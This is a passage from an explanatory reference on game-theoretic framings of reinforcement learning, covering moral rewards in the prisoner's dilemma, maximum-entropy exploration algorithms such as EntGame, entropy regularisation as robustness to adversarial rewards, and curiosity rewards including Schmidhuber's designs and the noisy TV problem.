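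Tennant and colleagues trained each version for 1,000 episodes and repeated the training five times. One opponent was tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the other player's last move. The model trained on game points learned to defect, while the utilitarian version learned to cooperate. The deontological version avoided defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time. It also learned to cooperate in general, although its reward gave no incentive to cooperate with a defector.

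The selfish version was trained to maximise its own points, but it scored fewer than the utilitarian version. Constant defection against tit-for-tat earns 1 point a round after the first, while constant cooperation earns 3. The training seems to have favoured the immediate payoff of each move over its effect on the opponent's next move.

The researchers also tested whether the models had learned a value that applied to other games. They renamed the actions "action3" and "action4" and tried four new payoff tables. The deontological version still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian version cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. It did so even in a game where mutual defection gives each player 4 points and mutual cooperation gives each player 1, although a model that had learned to maximise the players' total would aim for mutual defection.

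Other tests suggest that the models had partly learned which label to choose. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the selfish model kept choosing "action2" and so appeared highly moral, while the morally trained ones appeared worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect even with new labels. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the moral principle generalises.

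Unconditional cooperation also leaves a player open to exploitation. In this dilemma, a player with w = 1 cooperates even with a constant defector. The player gets 0 and the defector gets 4, but the player prefers this to mutual defection because the total is 4 points instead of 2. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier to exploit.

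### Caring about some players and not others

A single w treats all other players alike. Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, placed agents in a network and had each add the rewards of selected others to its own. They cite interdependence theory as the source of this kind of transformation. They compared three rules for whom an agent cares about:

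- everyone it is directly connected to
- only those with whom it forms a closed triangle, in which all three are connected
- only those on a shortest path to the network's most central agent, including that agent itself

Groups of 5 to 20 agents learned to play two standard games, with five training runs for each setting. In Cleanup, agents collect apples, which stop growing unless an agent spends time removing waste from the water supply. Gao and Ventresca scored each agent from 0 (only harvests) to 1 (only cleans).

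The effect is clearest in a star-shaped network, where four agents are connected to a hub but not to each other. When agents cared about their direct connections, the hub scored 1 in all five runs. It cleaned and never collected apples, while the others ate. This follows from the weights, since the hub values all five agents' apples equally, while each outer agent values only its own and the hub's. When every agent cared about the most central agent instead, the same hub became a free-rider. Across all the networks tested, the most central agents' average scores under this rule were between 0.007 and 0.032.

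Agents in triangles divided the labour. Some specialised in cleaning, with average scores of at least 0.983, and others in harvesting, with averages of at most 0.166. Agents outside the triangle did no cleaning and took advantage of those who did.

In the other game, Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents pick too many. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. When agents cared about their direct connections, the best-connected ones usually were among the most frequent shooters and collected the fewest apples. Gao and Ventresca interpret this as punishment of agents who were using up their neighbours' apples. They infer this from how often agents fired and what they earned, but shot counts don't show whether the targets had been over-harvesting. In the star network, the hub learned this behaviour in only two of five runs. In the other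 three, the outer agents fired at each other indiscriminately, and the group collected less than in any other network.

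## The environment as an opponent

LaValle's worst-case planning treats nature as a hostile player. In a related game, nature gains by being unpredictable. This game models agents motivated to visit everything equally often.

### Forecasting against nature

A forecaster announces a probability for each possible outcome, and nature then reveals one of them. If the forecaster gave that outcome probability q, the forecaster loses log₂(1/q) bits, which statisticians call logarithmic loss. The loss is 1 bit when q is 1/2 and 2 bits when q is 1/4. A forecaster who is completely certain loses nothing if right and an infinite number of bits if wrong.

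Logarithmic loss has some practical interpretations. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/q) binary digits for an outcome with probability q, so the average loss is the average length of a message. Grünwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, gives another example, a gambler who spreads all their money over lottery tickets and reinvests the winnings each round. When every ticket pays the same odds, the money grows fastest in the long run if the gambler divides it to minimise average logarithmic loss.

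A forecaster who knows the true probabilities p₁, p₂, … does best by announcing them. The average loss is then the entropy of the distribution:

H(p) = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

Suppose the forecaster knows only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 30%. In *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) treat such a problem as a zero-sum game. Nature picks a distribution from the allowed set, the forecaster picks a forecast, and nature gains what the forecaster loses. Nature's best choice is the allowed distribution with the highest entropy, which here is a 30% chance of rain. The forecaster's best choice is to announce 30% too.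 The forecaster then loses 0.88 bits on average if the true chance is 30% and 0.64 bits if it is 10%. Announcing 20% would raise the average loss to 0.92 bits if the true chance is 30%.

An example constructed for this reference shows why. A forecaster knows that a shop sells 0, 1 or 2 umbrellas a day, with an average of 4/7. The distribution with the highest entropy gives these outcomes probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A forecaster who announces it loses 0.81, 1.81 or 2.81 bits, so each extra umbrella sold adds exactly 1 bit to the loss. The average loss is therefore 0.81 + 4/7 = 1.38 bits, whichever distribution with that average nature chooses. If nature chooses 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the forecaster loses at least 1.38 bits on average, because no forecast does better than the true one. Neither player can improve, so this is an equilibrium.

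Grünwald and Dawid trace the result back at least to work by Topsøe in 1979, and extend it from logarithmic loss to many other kinds of loss. They assume that nature's choice does not depend on the forecast, whereas LaValle's hostile nature responds to the robot's move. The difference does not matter at this equilibrium, because the forecaster could announce the forecast in advance without losing more.

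They take no position on whether people should reason this way, and note that planning for the worst case has its own problems. Grünwald argues that the maximum-entropy forecast is better understood as a strategy for this game than as a guess about the truth. That forecast also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Someone who distinguishes three outcomes and knows nothing else gives each a probability of 1/3, while someone who cannot tell the second from the third gives the first a probability of 1/2.

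### Two rooms

An exploring agent can play nature's role in this game. It chooses where to go, and a forecaster tries to predict where it will be. The environment limits which visit distributions are possible, just as the 10–30% range limited the chance of rain.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, and at every step the agent chooses freely which one to spend it in. The forecaster predicts that the agent will keep dividing its time as it has so far, and the agent's reward is the forecaster's loss. If the agent has spent 9 of its first 12 steps in A, the forecast is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. Another step in A is worth log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits, and a step in B is worth log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The agent goes to B, which becomes less valuable the longer it stays:

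| Steps in A | Steps in B | Value of A (bits) | Value of B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.42 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.64 | 1.49 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

From then on, each step in one room makes the other slightly more valuable, so the agent's time stays close to an even split.

An even split is also the equilibrium. If the forecaster gives each room a probability of 1/2, the agent gets 1 bit whichever room it enters. If the agent divides its time evenly, the forecaster loses at least 1 bit on average. For example, a forecast of 3/4 and 1/4 would lose 1.21 bits.

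In other environments the equilibrium can be uneven. Suppose the agent has to spend at least 60% of its time in room A to recharge. Its highest possible entropy is then 0.97 bits, with a 60–40 split. Room B is still worth more than A (1.32 bits against 0.74), but the agent cannot spend any more time there.

As with Grünwald's three outcomes, the result depends on how the designer divides up the world. If the program counts A as one state and the corners of B as three, an agent that visits all four states equally will spend three quarters of its time in B.

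### The prediction game and EntGame

A real agent usually has to learn how its environment works while it explores. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for this problem called EntGame. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, in an environment with S states, A actions and no outside reward. It aims to spread its visits as evenly as possible, both at each step and over the whole episode.

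If d is the visit distribution and d̄ is the forecast, the game is:

max over d of min over d̄ of Σ d(s, a) log(1/d̄(s, a))

The sum runs over all states s and actions a, and over the steps of the episode. One player, the sampler, chooses d from the visit distributions that the environment allows. The other, the forecaster, may choose any probabilities. For a given d, the best forecast is d itself, which makes the sum equal to the entropy of d. Solving the game therefore means finding the visit distribution with the highest entropy.

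In each episode, EntGame goes through four steps:

1. The forecaster counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state at that step of earlier episodes. It adds 1 to every count and turns the counts into probabilities. The added 1 keeps the reward for an untried action from being infinite.
2. The sampler sets the reward for each state and action at log(1/d̄), so rare ones earn more.
3. The sampler plans the policy that would earn the most, using its current estimate of how the environment responds to actions. It adds a bonus where this estimate is uncertain, so that it does not neglect places it knows little about.
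4. The agent follows this policy for one episode and updates the counts and the estimate.

The final output is a mixture of all the policies. Before each episode, the agent picks one of them at random and follows it to the end.

The forecaster here predicts where the agent will go, whereas the predictor in a curious agent usually predicts the results of the agent's actions.

Tiapkin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the highest possible entropy with probability at least 1 − δ. They compared it with the bounds for three earlier algorithms: MaxEnt (Hazan and colleagues, 2019), Toc-UCRL2 (Cheung, 2019), and MetaEnt, a special case of the method in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021). The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and the last column applies when ε is very small.

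| Algorithm | Bound on episodes | Increase when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Toc-UCRL2 | H⁴S²A/ε² + H³S/ε³ | 8 times |
| MetaEnt | H⁴S²A/(δ²ε²) + H³S/ε³ | 8 times |
| EntGame | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε | 4 times |
| RegEntGame | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε | 4 times |

EntGame's bound grows more slowly because its forecaster needs only the average of all visits so far, so one episode from each policy is enough. MaxEnt and MetaEnt have to estimate each policy's visit distribution accurately before moving on to the next.

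RegEntGame, a variant by Tiapkin and colleagues, also rewards the sampler for choosing actions randomly. The first term of its bound on the number of episodes is much smaller than EntGame's, but the second is very large. With 31 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, its bound is lower than EntGame's only when ε is below about 6.5 billionths, if the constants are ignored (this reference's own calculation). The bound is important mainly for theory, because it shows that at high accuracy, visiting everything evenly takes fewer episodes than preparing for every possible reward. Other researchers had already proved that preparing for every possible reward takes at least on the order of H³S²A/ε² episodes. Nobody has yet proved the minimum number of episodes needed to visit everything evenly.

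An agent can be unpredictable without visiting every state. Tiapkin and colleagues also studied the entropy of the whole path an agent takes. When each action has a predictable effect, choosing every action at random maximises this path entropy. But an agent that moves left or right at random keeps doubling back and covers little ground. In a test environment with 31 states arranged in a double chain, the policy with maximum visit entropy spread its visits more evenly than the policy with maximum path entropy, which behaved almost like a random one.

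### From entropy to any convex goal

Zahavy and colleagues extended the game to many other goals. They work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of states, actions and rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of r(s, a) × d(s, a), where r is a fixed reward and d, the visit distribution, is the share of time spent taking each action in each state, so doubling that share doubles the action's contribution. Zahavy and colleagues instead minimise a convex function f(d). A function is convex if its value for a mixture of two visit distributions is never higher than the same mixture of its values for each distribution.

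Maximising entropy is a goal of this type because negative entropy is convex. Imitation is another, where f(d) is the distance between the agent's visit distribution and an expert's. A third is maximising a reward while keeping some cost below a limit.

The step that turns such a goal into a game is Fenchel duality. A smooth convex curve lies on or above all its tangent lines and touches each of them, so its height at any point is the height of the highest tangent there. In symbols:

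f(d) = max over λ of [λ · d − f\*(λ)]

Here λ is the slope of a tangent, with one number for each state and action, and λ · d is the sum of those numbers weighted by visits. The term f\*(λ), which sets the height of the tangent, is the largest value of λ · y − f(y) over all y.

In the two-room example, let x be the share of time in A and let f be minus the entropy. The tangent to f at x = 3/4 is the line −0.42x − 2(1 − x). Its coefficients are the negatives of the two rooms' values after the agent has spent three quarters of its time in A. The line touches the curve of f at x = 3/4, where both equal −0.81. At x = 1/2 the line is at −1.21, below the curve at −1. Choosing a tangent is therefore the same as choosing a forecast, and the forecaster's game is a special case of the general one.

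Minimising f becomes a zero-sum game. A policy player chooses d to make λ · d − f\*(λ) small, and a cost player chooses λ to make it large. For any fixed λ, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ, so any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can serve as the policy player.

In each round, the cost player sets λ from all the visit distributions so far, and the policy player responds with a new policy. A simple rule is to set λ to the slope of f at the average of those distributions. When f is minus the entropy, this gives each room a reward of log₂(1/share), plus a constant that makes no difference. The policy player can solve each round's problem completely or only improve its policy a little before the reward changes again.

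The guarantee applies to d̄, the average of the visit distributions. It follows from two bounds on the average of λ · d − f\*(λ), the amount the policy player loses and the cost player gains in a round. A player's regret is how much worse it did per round than the best single choice in hindsight.

- The cost player's best fixed λ would have earned f(d̄) per round. If its regret is at most δ, the average payment is at least f(d̄) − δ.
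- The policy player could have used the optimal visit distribution d\* throughout and paid at most f(d\*) per round. If its regret is at most ε, the average payment is at most f(d\*) + ε.

Together these give f(d̄) ≤ f(d\*) + ε + δ. With standard learning rules, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√K over K rounds, so running four times as many rounds halves the error.

The individual policies may never converge. In the two rooms, a policy player that always chooses the room with the higher reward spends one round entirely in A, the next entirely in B, and so on. Only the average of its policies approaches an even split. If the agent then picks one of these policies at random for each new episode, it will spend every episode in a single room, and its visits will even out only across many episodes. It can avoid this by following the average policy, flipping a coin at every step to choose a room.

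A goal defined on long-run visits cannot distinguish one long journey that covers everything from many short ones that each cover a part. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) notes this limit and contrasts such goals with those defined over a finite number of attempts, which can rank individual journeys.

### Why no fixed reward can replace the game

The reward in these games keeps changing. Zahavy and colleagues proved that for some goals, no fixed reward would have the same effect.

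In the two-room example, a designer could fix a reward of a for each step in A and b for each step in B. If a is larger, the best policy is to spend all the time in A. If b is larger, the best policy is to spend all the time in B. If they are equal, every division of time is equally good, including never leaving A. Only an even split maximises entropy, but no choice of a and b makes it the only best policy.

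Rewarding the agent for changing rooms makes it alternate, which divides its time evenly between them. This reward fails if the goal covers actions as well as rooms, so that the agent should stay and switch equally often in each room, because an agent rewarded only for switching never stays. Any other fixed reward has the same weakness, because every fixed reward has a best policy that always takes the same action in the same room. Such a policy can visit at most two of the four combinations of room and action, so it cannot be a best policy for the entropy goal, which requires visiting all four evenly.

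The desired policy can still be optimal under a fixed reward. If the two rooms have equal rewards, an even split is one of the best policies, but the reward doesn't favor it over the others. The proof also assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. It doesn't cover a reward such as log₂(1/share so far), because its value depends on the agent's history, even though the formula itself never changes.

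This makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a fixed reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal. An observer who saw the agent divide its time evenly might conclude that the rooms were equally rewarding and expect the agent to be just as content to stay in A.

Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, give a case where standard methods rule out the true reward. A ship's captain prefers port A, but the direct route passes through dangerous water and the captain knows that tired people make mistakes. The captain therefore takes a safer path to port B. The captain's goal combines the reward with a penalty for departing from easy, habitual behaviour. Standard methods consider only the reward, and because sailing to B would be a mistake under the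 true reward, they reject it.

### Whether the opponent is needed

The cost player in these games is a calculation inside the algorithm, and the environment does not oppose the agent, so one could object that the opponent is only a mathematical device.

The strongest evidence for this comes from algorithms that solve the same problem without an opponent. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) describes one called EVE, which also needs no trial episodes. It repeats a calculation that balances the routes into each state and action against the routes out, until the numbers stop changing. In a small grid with a cliff, EVE reached higher entropy in fewer updates than MaxEnt and other methods that keep revising a reward. The rewards in several of those methods oscillated until the researchers slowed the changes down. But EVE works only when actions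 have deterministic effects, and in the experiment it was given a complete map of those effects, which an agent that has to discover its environment would not have at the start.

The same goals can also describe a game without an adversary. Çelikok and colleagues use a result by Geist and colleagues, who showed that an agent with one of these goals is equivalent to a large crowd of agents whose rewards depend on where the others are. In the two-room example, everyone prefers the emptier room, and the crowd is at equilibrium when it is evenly divided. The same mathematics can therefore describe either a hostile forecaster or a crowd, so neither description is evidence of what the agent's surroundings actually contain.

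The game is still useful in practice because it explains why the reward has to change and lets researchers build an exploring agent from standard learning algorithms, using their regret bounds to guarantee how well the agent will do. It does not explain why visiting states evenly is a worthwhile goal. The designer chooses that goal and also decides how to divide the world into states.

### When the reward itself could change

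The opponent has a more concrete meaning when an agent has an outside reward that the designer is unsure is right. Designers often regularise such a reward by adding an entropy bonus, to stop the agent from settling on one behaviour too early. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that the resulting policy is also optimal under the worst reward an adversary could choose, if the adversary is penalised for departing from the original reward. The result covers all convex goals.

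*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) derives exactly which changes an entropy bonus on visited states protects against. In the two rooms, suppose a step in A earns 1, a step in B earns 0, and the agent gets a bonus equal to the entropy of its visits in bits. The adversary may cut the reward in one room only if it raises the reward in the other enough. Specifically, 2 to the power of the cut must average at most 1 over the two rooms, with a rise counting as a negative cut.

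| Share of time in A | Original reward | Entropy | Reward in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.918 | 0.585 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In every row, the worst case equals the original reward plus the entropy minus 1, so the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also maximises the worst case. Here that policy spends 2/3 of its time in A, and the adversary's best response is to set the reward in both rooms to 0.585 (this reference's own calculation). An agent that always stays in A can lose almost all of its reward, because the adversary can push A's reward close to 0 while raising the reward in the room the agent never visits.

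Ashlag and colleagues compared this bonus with the more common bonus for random actions. They trained agents to cross an empty grid and then blocked part of it with a large wall. Agents with the state bonus reached the goal more often than those with only the action bonus or none. The state bonus also helped more when the researchers moved the goal, but the action bonus was slightly better when they scattered small obstacles evenly over the grid. These results fit the way the bonuses work, because random actions spread an agent around one route, while visiting states evenly encourages it to learn several.

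But the wall changes the effects of actions, and the exact guarantee covers only changes in reward. Ashlag and colleagues proved that no entropy bonus can exactly match the worst case over changes in the effects of actions. If every state earns the same reward, these changes cannot affect the total, so an exact correction would be zero, but the entropy bonus is not zero. For such changes, they could prove only a lower limit on performance. They also showed that an entropy bonus can make an agent's bad outcomes arbitrarily worse, because it does not favour routes with predictable returns.

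The protection also depends on measuring entropy well. An agent that estimates its entropy from a single episode can score highly by always taking the longest possible route to the goal, which visits many states but leaves the agent with only one route. In a task where a simulated arm pushes a puck, agents that estimated entropy from too few episodes could do worse than agents with only the action bonus when a wall was in the way. Their performance without the wall was almost unchanged, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem.

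### Limits, several players and language models

Recent work applies these games to agents whose exploration is restricted. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) notes that ordinary methods for maximising entropy cannot guarantee that an agent respects safety or resource limits. In the framework of Zahavy and colleagues, the cost player can also set a penalty for breaking a limit. Suppose room B is dangerous and the agent may spend at most 30% of its time there. At a 70–30 split, each step earns 0.51 bits in A and 1.74 bits in B, so a penalty of 1.22 bits per step in B removes the incentive to stay there longer.

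*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* studies the same kind of goal in games where players oppose each other. Each player's result can depend on visit distributions in ways that no fixed reward captures. The opponent is an actual player with its own policy, in addition to any cost player that an algorithm uses to find a solution.

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) applies the idea to language models, with possible answers in place of rooms. A policy player generates answers, and a second player sets a target distribution that determines the rewards. When the goal is diversity, the second player is an adversary, and the game leads to a reward that other researchers had already proposed on intuitive grounds. The model generates a group of answers to the same question, and the reward for each is the logarithm of one over its share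 of the group. If six of eight answers are the same and the other two match each other, each common answer gets 0.42 bits and each rare one gets 2, as in the two rooms.

This reward favors rare answers whether or not they are correct. It is also very high for an answer that appears only once in a large group, so Mohri and colleagues suggest a milder reward, one minus the answer's share, which here gives 0.25 and 0.75. They did not test either reward on a language model. Their experiments used the opposite goal, in which the second player cooperates and the model gets a higher reward for agreeing with its own other answers. This raised the accuracy of three small models on a set of school mathematics problems by 3 to 9 percentage points.

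## Curiosity as a contest between an actor and a predictor

In 1990, before EntGame, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a game as a form of artificial curiosity. A predictor forecasts the results of an agent's actions, and the agent looks for actions whose results the predictor gets wrong.

### The 1990 design

Schmidhuber was training neural networks in pairs. A controller chose actions, and a world model learned to predict what the controller would observe next. The controller used the model to learn which actions would bring reward. In *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, Schmidhuber (1990) warned that a controller learning alongside its model might keep repeating the same useless actions. The model would then get no new data and stop improving, and both networks could remain stuck.

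Curiosity gives the controller a reason to try something else. Each step of the design goes as follows:

1. The controller chooses an action.
2. The model predicts what the controller will observe as a result.
3. The environment produces the observation, and the gap between the two is the prediction error.
4. The model adjusts itself to make a smaller error in similar situations.
5. The controller receives the error as its reward, and learns to choose actions that lead to large errors.

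The controller maximises what the model minimises, so the game is zero-sum. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, argues that generative adversarial networks, a well-known method for generating images, are the same game with only one move. One network produces an image, and the other predicts whether it belongs to a set of real images.

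### Where the contest ends

Suppose a machine has a lamp and two buttons. The first button always lights the lamp, and the second lights it at random half the time. The model forecasts the chance that the lamp will light. Its error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't.

If the model's first forecast for the first button is 0.5 and each press closes half the remaining gap to 1, its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.063 and then to 0.016. After a few presses, the controller has almost nothing left to gain from pressing it. Schmidhuber describes the controller as getting "bored" and turning to parts of the environment that the model still predicts badly.

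If every part of the environment is predictable and the model can learn all of it, the game has an equilibrium in which the model predicts everything correctly. Neither player can then improve, because the model's error is zero whatever the controller does. The controller gets no reward from any action, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. Real networks learn in small steps and may not reach this equilibrium. The convergence proofs that Schmidhuber cites are for image generation and a related method, and they guarantee only that learning settles at a stable point, which may not be the best one.

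The second button lights the lamp at random, half the time. The best forecast is therefore 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 whether or not the lamp lights, and practice cannot lower it. The controller can get a reward of 0.25 from every press of this button indefinitely, but only about 0.33 in total from the first, so it ends up pressing the random button. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after an agent that gets stuck in front of a screen showing white noise. A pattern too complicated for the model to learn has the same effect.

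Better learning would not fix this, because pressing the random button forever is an equilibrium of the game. The controller gains nothing by switching as long as the model's error on the first button is 0.25 or less. This is true even if the model still forecasts 0.5 for the first button, so the game can reach equilibrium before the model has learned to predict the only button it could learn to predict.

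### Rewarding improvement

A year later, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposed rewarding the controller for the model's improvement instead of its errors. The table compares the two rewards, assuming the model's forecast for the random button stays at 0.5.

| Press | Error reward, predictable button | Error reward, random button | Improvement reward, predictable button | Improvement reward, random button |
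|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.250 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Total if pressed for ever | 0.333 | unlimited | 0.250 | 0 |

Replacing the error reward with the improvement reward also removes the opposition between the controller's interests and the model's. The controller now gains when the model gets better rather than when it does badly.

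But improvement is hard to measure when results are noisy. Suppose the model moves its forecast halfway towards every result, including those of the random button. It forecasts 0.5, the lamp lights, and the forecast rises to 0.75. Measured on that one result, the error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.063, the same apparent improvement as on the predictable button. The next press can move the forecast back. Over many presses, this false improvement averages 0.25 a press (this reference's own calculation), and the controller is no better off than under the error reward.

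Schmidhuber's design avoids this with another network that learns to estimate the model's usual error in each situation. The controller's reward is the change in that estimate. For a random button, the estimate drifts up and down around a fixed level, so the changes average out to zero.

Schmidhuber tested the design in a simulated world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others were fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. The experiment compared the design only with random exploration, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding improvement instead of error.

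A 1995 version used a model that estimated the probability of each result. It rewarded the controller for information gain, a measure of how much each new observation changed those estimates. The controller gets some reward for pressing a button with random results while the model is learning that the odds are even, and less and less afterwards.

### Betting on experiments

In 1997 Schmidhuber brought back the zero-sum contest in another form. A single agent contains two policies, the "left brain" and the "right brain". Together they write a program that carries out an experiment with a yes-or-no result, and each can predict the result. If their predictions differ, they may agree to run the experiment and bet on the result. The policy that is wrong loses the stake, for example 1, to the other.

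The policies have little incentive to bet on noise. If they bet on the random button, each is equally likely to win or lose 1, so neither can expect to gain. On the predictable button, a policy that knows the pattern beats one that does not. The loser then has an incentive to learn the pattern, and once both know it, they have nothing to bet on. According to Schmidhuber, the policies stop pursuing both results that each can predict and results that neither can. A small penalty for each step of computation also steers them towards simple experiments.

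The scheme relies on the policies misjudging their chances. One policy's expected gain is the other's expected loss, so if both estimated their chances accurately, the one likely to lose would refuse the bet. Experiments take place only while at least one policy overestimates its chances or has not yet learned to refuse.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, return to the single controller and try to separate the error that the model can still remove from the error that it can't. They start from an ideal reward, the total fall in the model's error over everything the agent has seen so far. Computing this at every step would mean testing the model on its whole history. But if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up over a run. If the error on some observation falls from 0.25 to 0.063 to 0.016, the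 two falls add up to 0.25 − 0.016, the first error minus the last. The reward for each visit can therefore be:

reward = current error − error that will remain at the end of training

The final error is not available in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. After each model update, the critic trains on the remaining error. For the random button, the reward should settle near 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

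Earlier rewards correspond to different estimates of the final error. Estimating it as zero gives the 1990 reward. Estimating it as the error left after one update, measured on the same observation, gives a one-step version of the 1991 reward, which has the measurement problem described above.

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method in a grid of 30 × 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 binary pixels. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern, while the pixels in the right half are random and change at every visit. The model predicts the pixels from the cell's position, and the table gives its average error on the left half after 35,000 steps, over five runs. Random network distillation, one of the competing methods, trains a network to imitate a fixed random network and rewards the agent for inputs on which it still imitates poorly.

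| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate (Curiosity-Critic) | 1.86 |
| Random network distillation, using position | 2.22 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 2.35 |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation, using pixels | 6.84 |
| Error | 7.11 |

The agent rewarded for error stayed among the random cells, as the theory predicts. Curiosity-Critic spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for an agent that moved at random. By step 400, the critic's estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the true noise level, long before the model had learned the fixed patterns.

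Four of the rival rewards did worse than no reward, partly because the grid has no obstacles, so an agent moving at random easily wanders into the learnable half. The result for the visit bonus is still surprising, since an agent that visited all cells equally would spend half its time in that half. The result may reflect how the agent learned from the bonus more than the bonus itself.

Bhaskara and Wang point out that the critic corrects some of its own mistakes. If it underestimates the noise in a cell, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning, which gives the critic more data. But if it overestimates the noise, the agent returns less often to a cell it could still learn from, and the critic gets less data to correct itself. The grid is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because neighbouring cells in the learnable half have similar patterns, which makes it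 easy for the critic to generalise. The researchers have not yet tried the method in larger environments.

### Empowerment

A low prediction error is only one thing an agent might want from its surroundings. Another is control. Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it observes next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it for a state s as:

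empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

Here A is the action, S′ is the next state, and p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. H(S′) is the entropy of the next state, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known. The difference is high when the agent can reach many states and can reliably choose among them. In the middle of a grid, with moves in four directions, the difference is 2 bits. If all four moves instead led to a random cell drawn from the same distribution, it would be zero, because the choice of action would have no effect.

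Empowerment gives no reward for noise, but Belikov notes that an agent can have high empowerment while staying in a small area, as long as it can move among many states there.

### The alarm environment

These rewards all aim at exploration, but an agent that earns the most reward does not necessarily learn the most. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, built a small environment to test this. It contains a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes:

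- **Inspect:** the display shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then turns off.
- **Play:** the display stays on but never gives that answer. It shows a digit that the agent controls with two buttons, and a colour that changes at random.

The agent hears the alarm in either mode and knows exactly how the display works, so the only unknown is whether and when the alarm will ring.

Viteri and colleagues compare two policies by asking whether the history one collects could replace the history the other would have collected. A procedure uses the first policy's record of actions and observations, along with random numbers, to generate an imitation of the second policy's record. The same procedure must be used in every world, with no information about the world beyond that record. The first policy explores at least as well as the second if a long enough record makes the imitation as accurate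 as desired, even in the world where it is least accurate.

An agent that inspects can imitate one that plays by copying the alarm signals from its own record and generating the digits and colours from the known rule. The reverse is impossible because, however long the alarm has been silent, the playing agent's record is the same whether the alarm will ring later or never ring. An imitator must therefore use the same odds for the startup answer in both cases, so in one of them the answer is wrong at least half the time. A policy that inspects with probability s has an error of (1 − s)/2, which is zero only when s = 1, so inspecting is strictly better by this criterion.

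### Why some rewards favour the display

Three kinds of reward lead an agent to play, each for its own reason.

A count-based bonus rewards observations that have been rare so far. In the version Viteri and colleagues analyse, an observation seen n times before gives a bonus of 1/√(n + 1). An agent that inspects sees almost only zeros, because the display is off and the alarm is nearly always silent. Over 100 observations it can collect at most about 20.6. An agent that plays and always presses the same button sees two symbols other than zero about 25 times each, and collects about 30 (this reference's own calculation). Viteri and colleagues proved that every best policy skips inspection whenever the agent sums its bonuses over 64 or more observations.

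A surprise reward is the logarithmic loss of a forecaster given the display's rule. The agent earns 1 bit from the random colour each time the active display shows something, and nothing from the blank display. The alarm is also at least as surprising on average to an agent that has not inspected as to one that has. Playing is therefore better for any discount factor between 0 and 1. This is the noisy TV problem again, except that the agent has a perfect model of the noise from the start.

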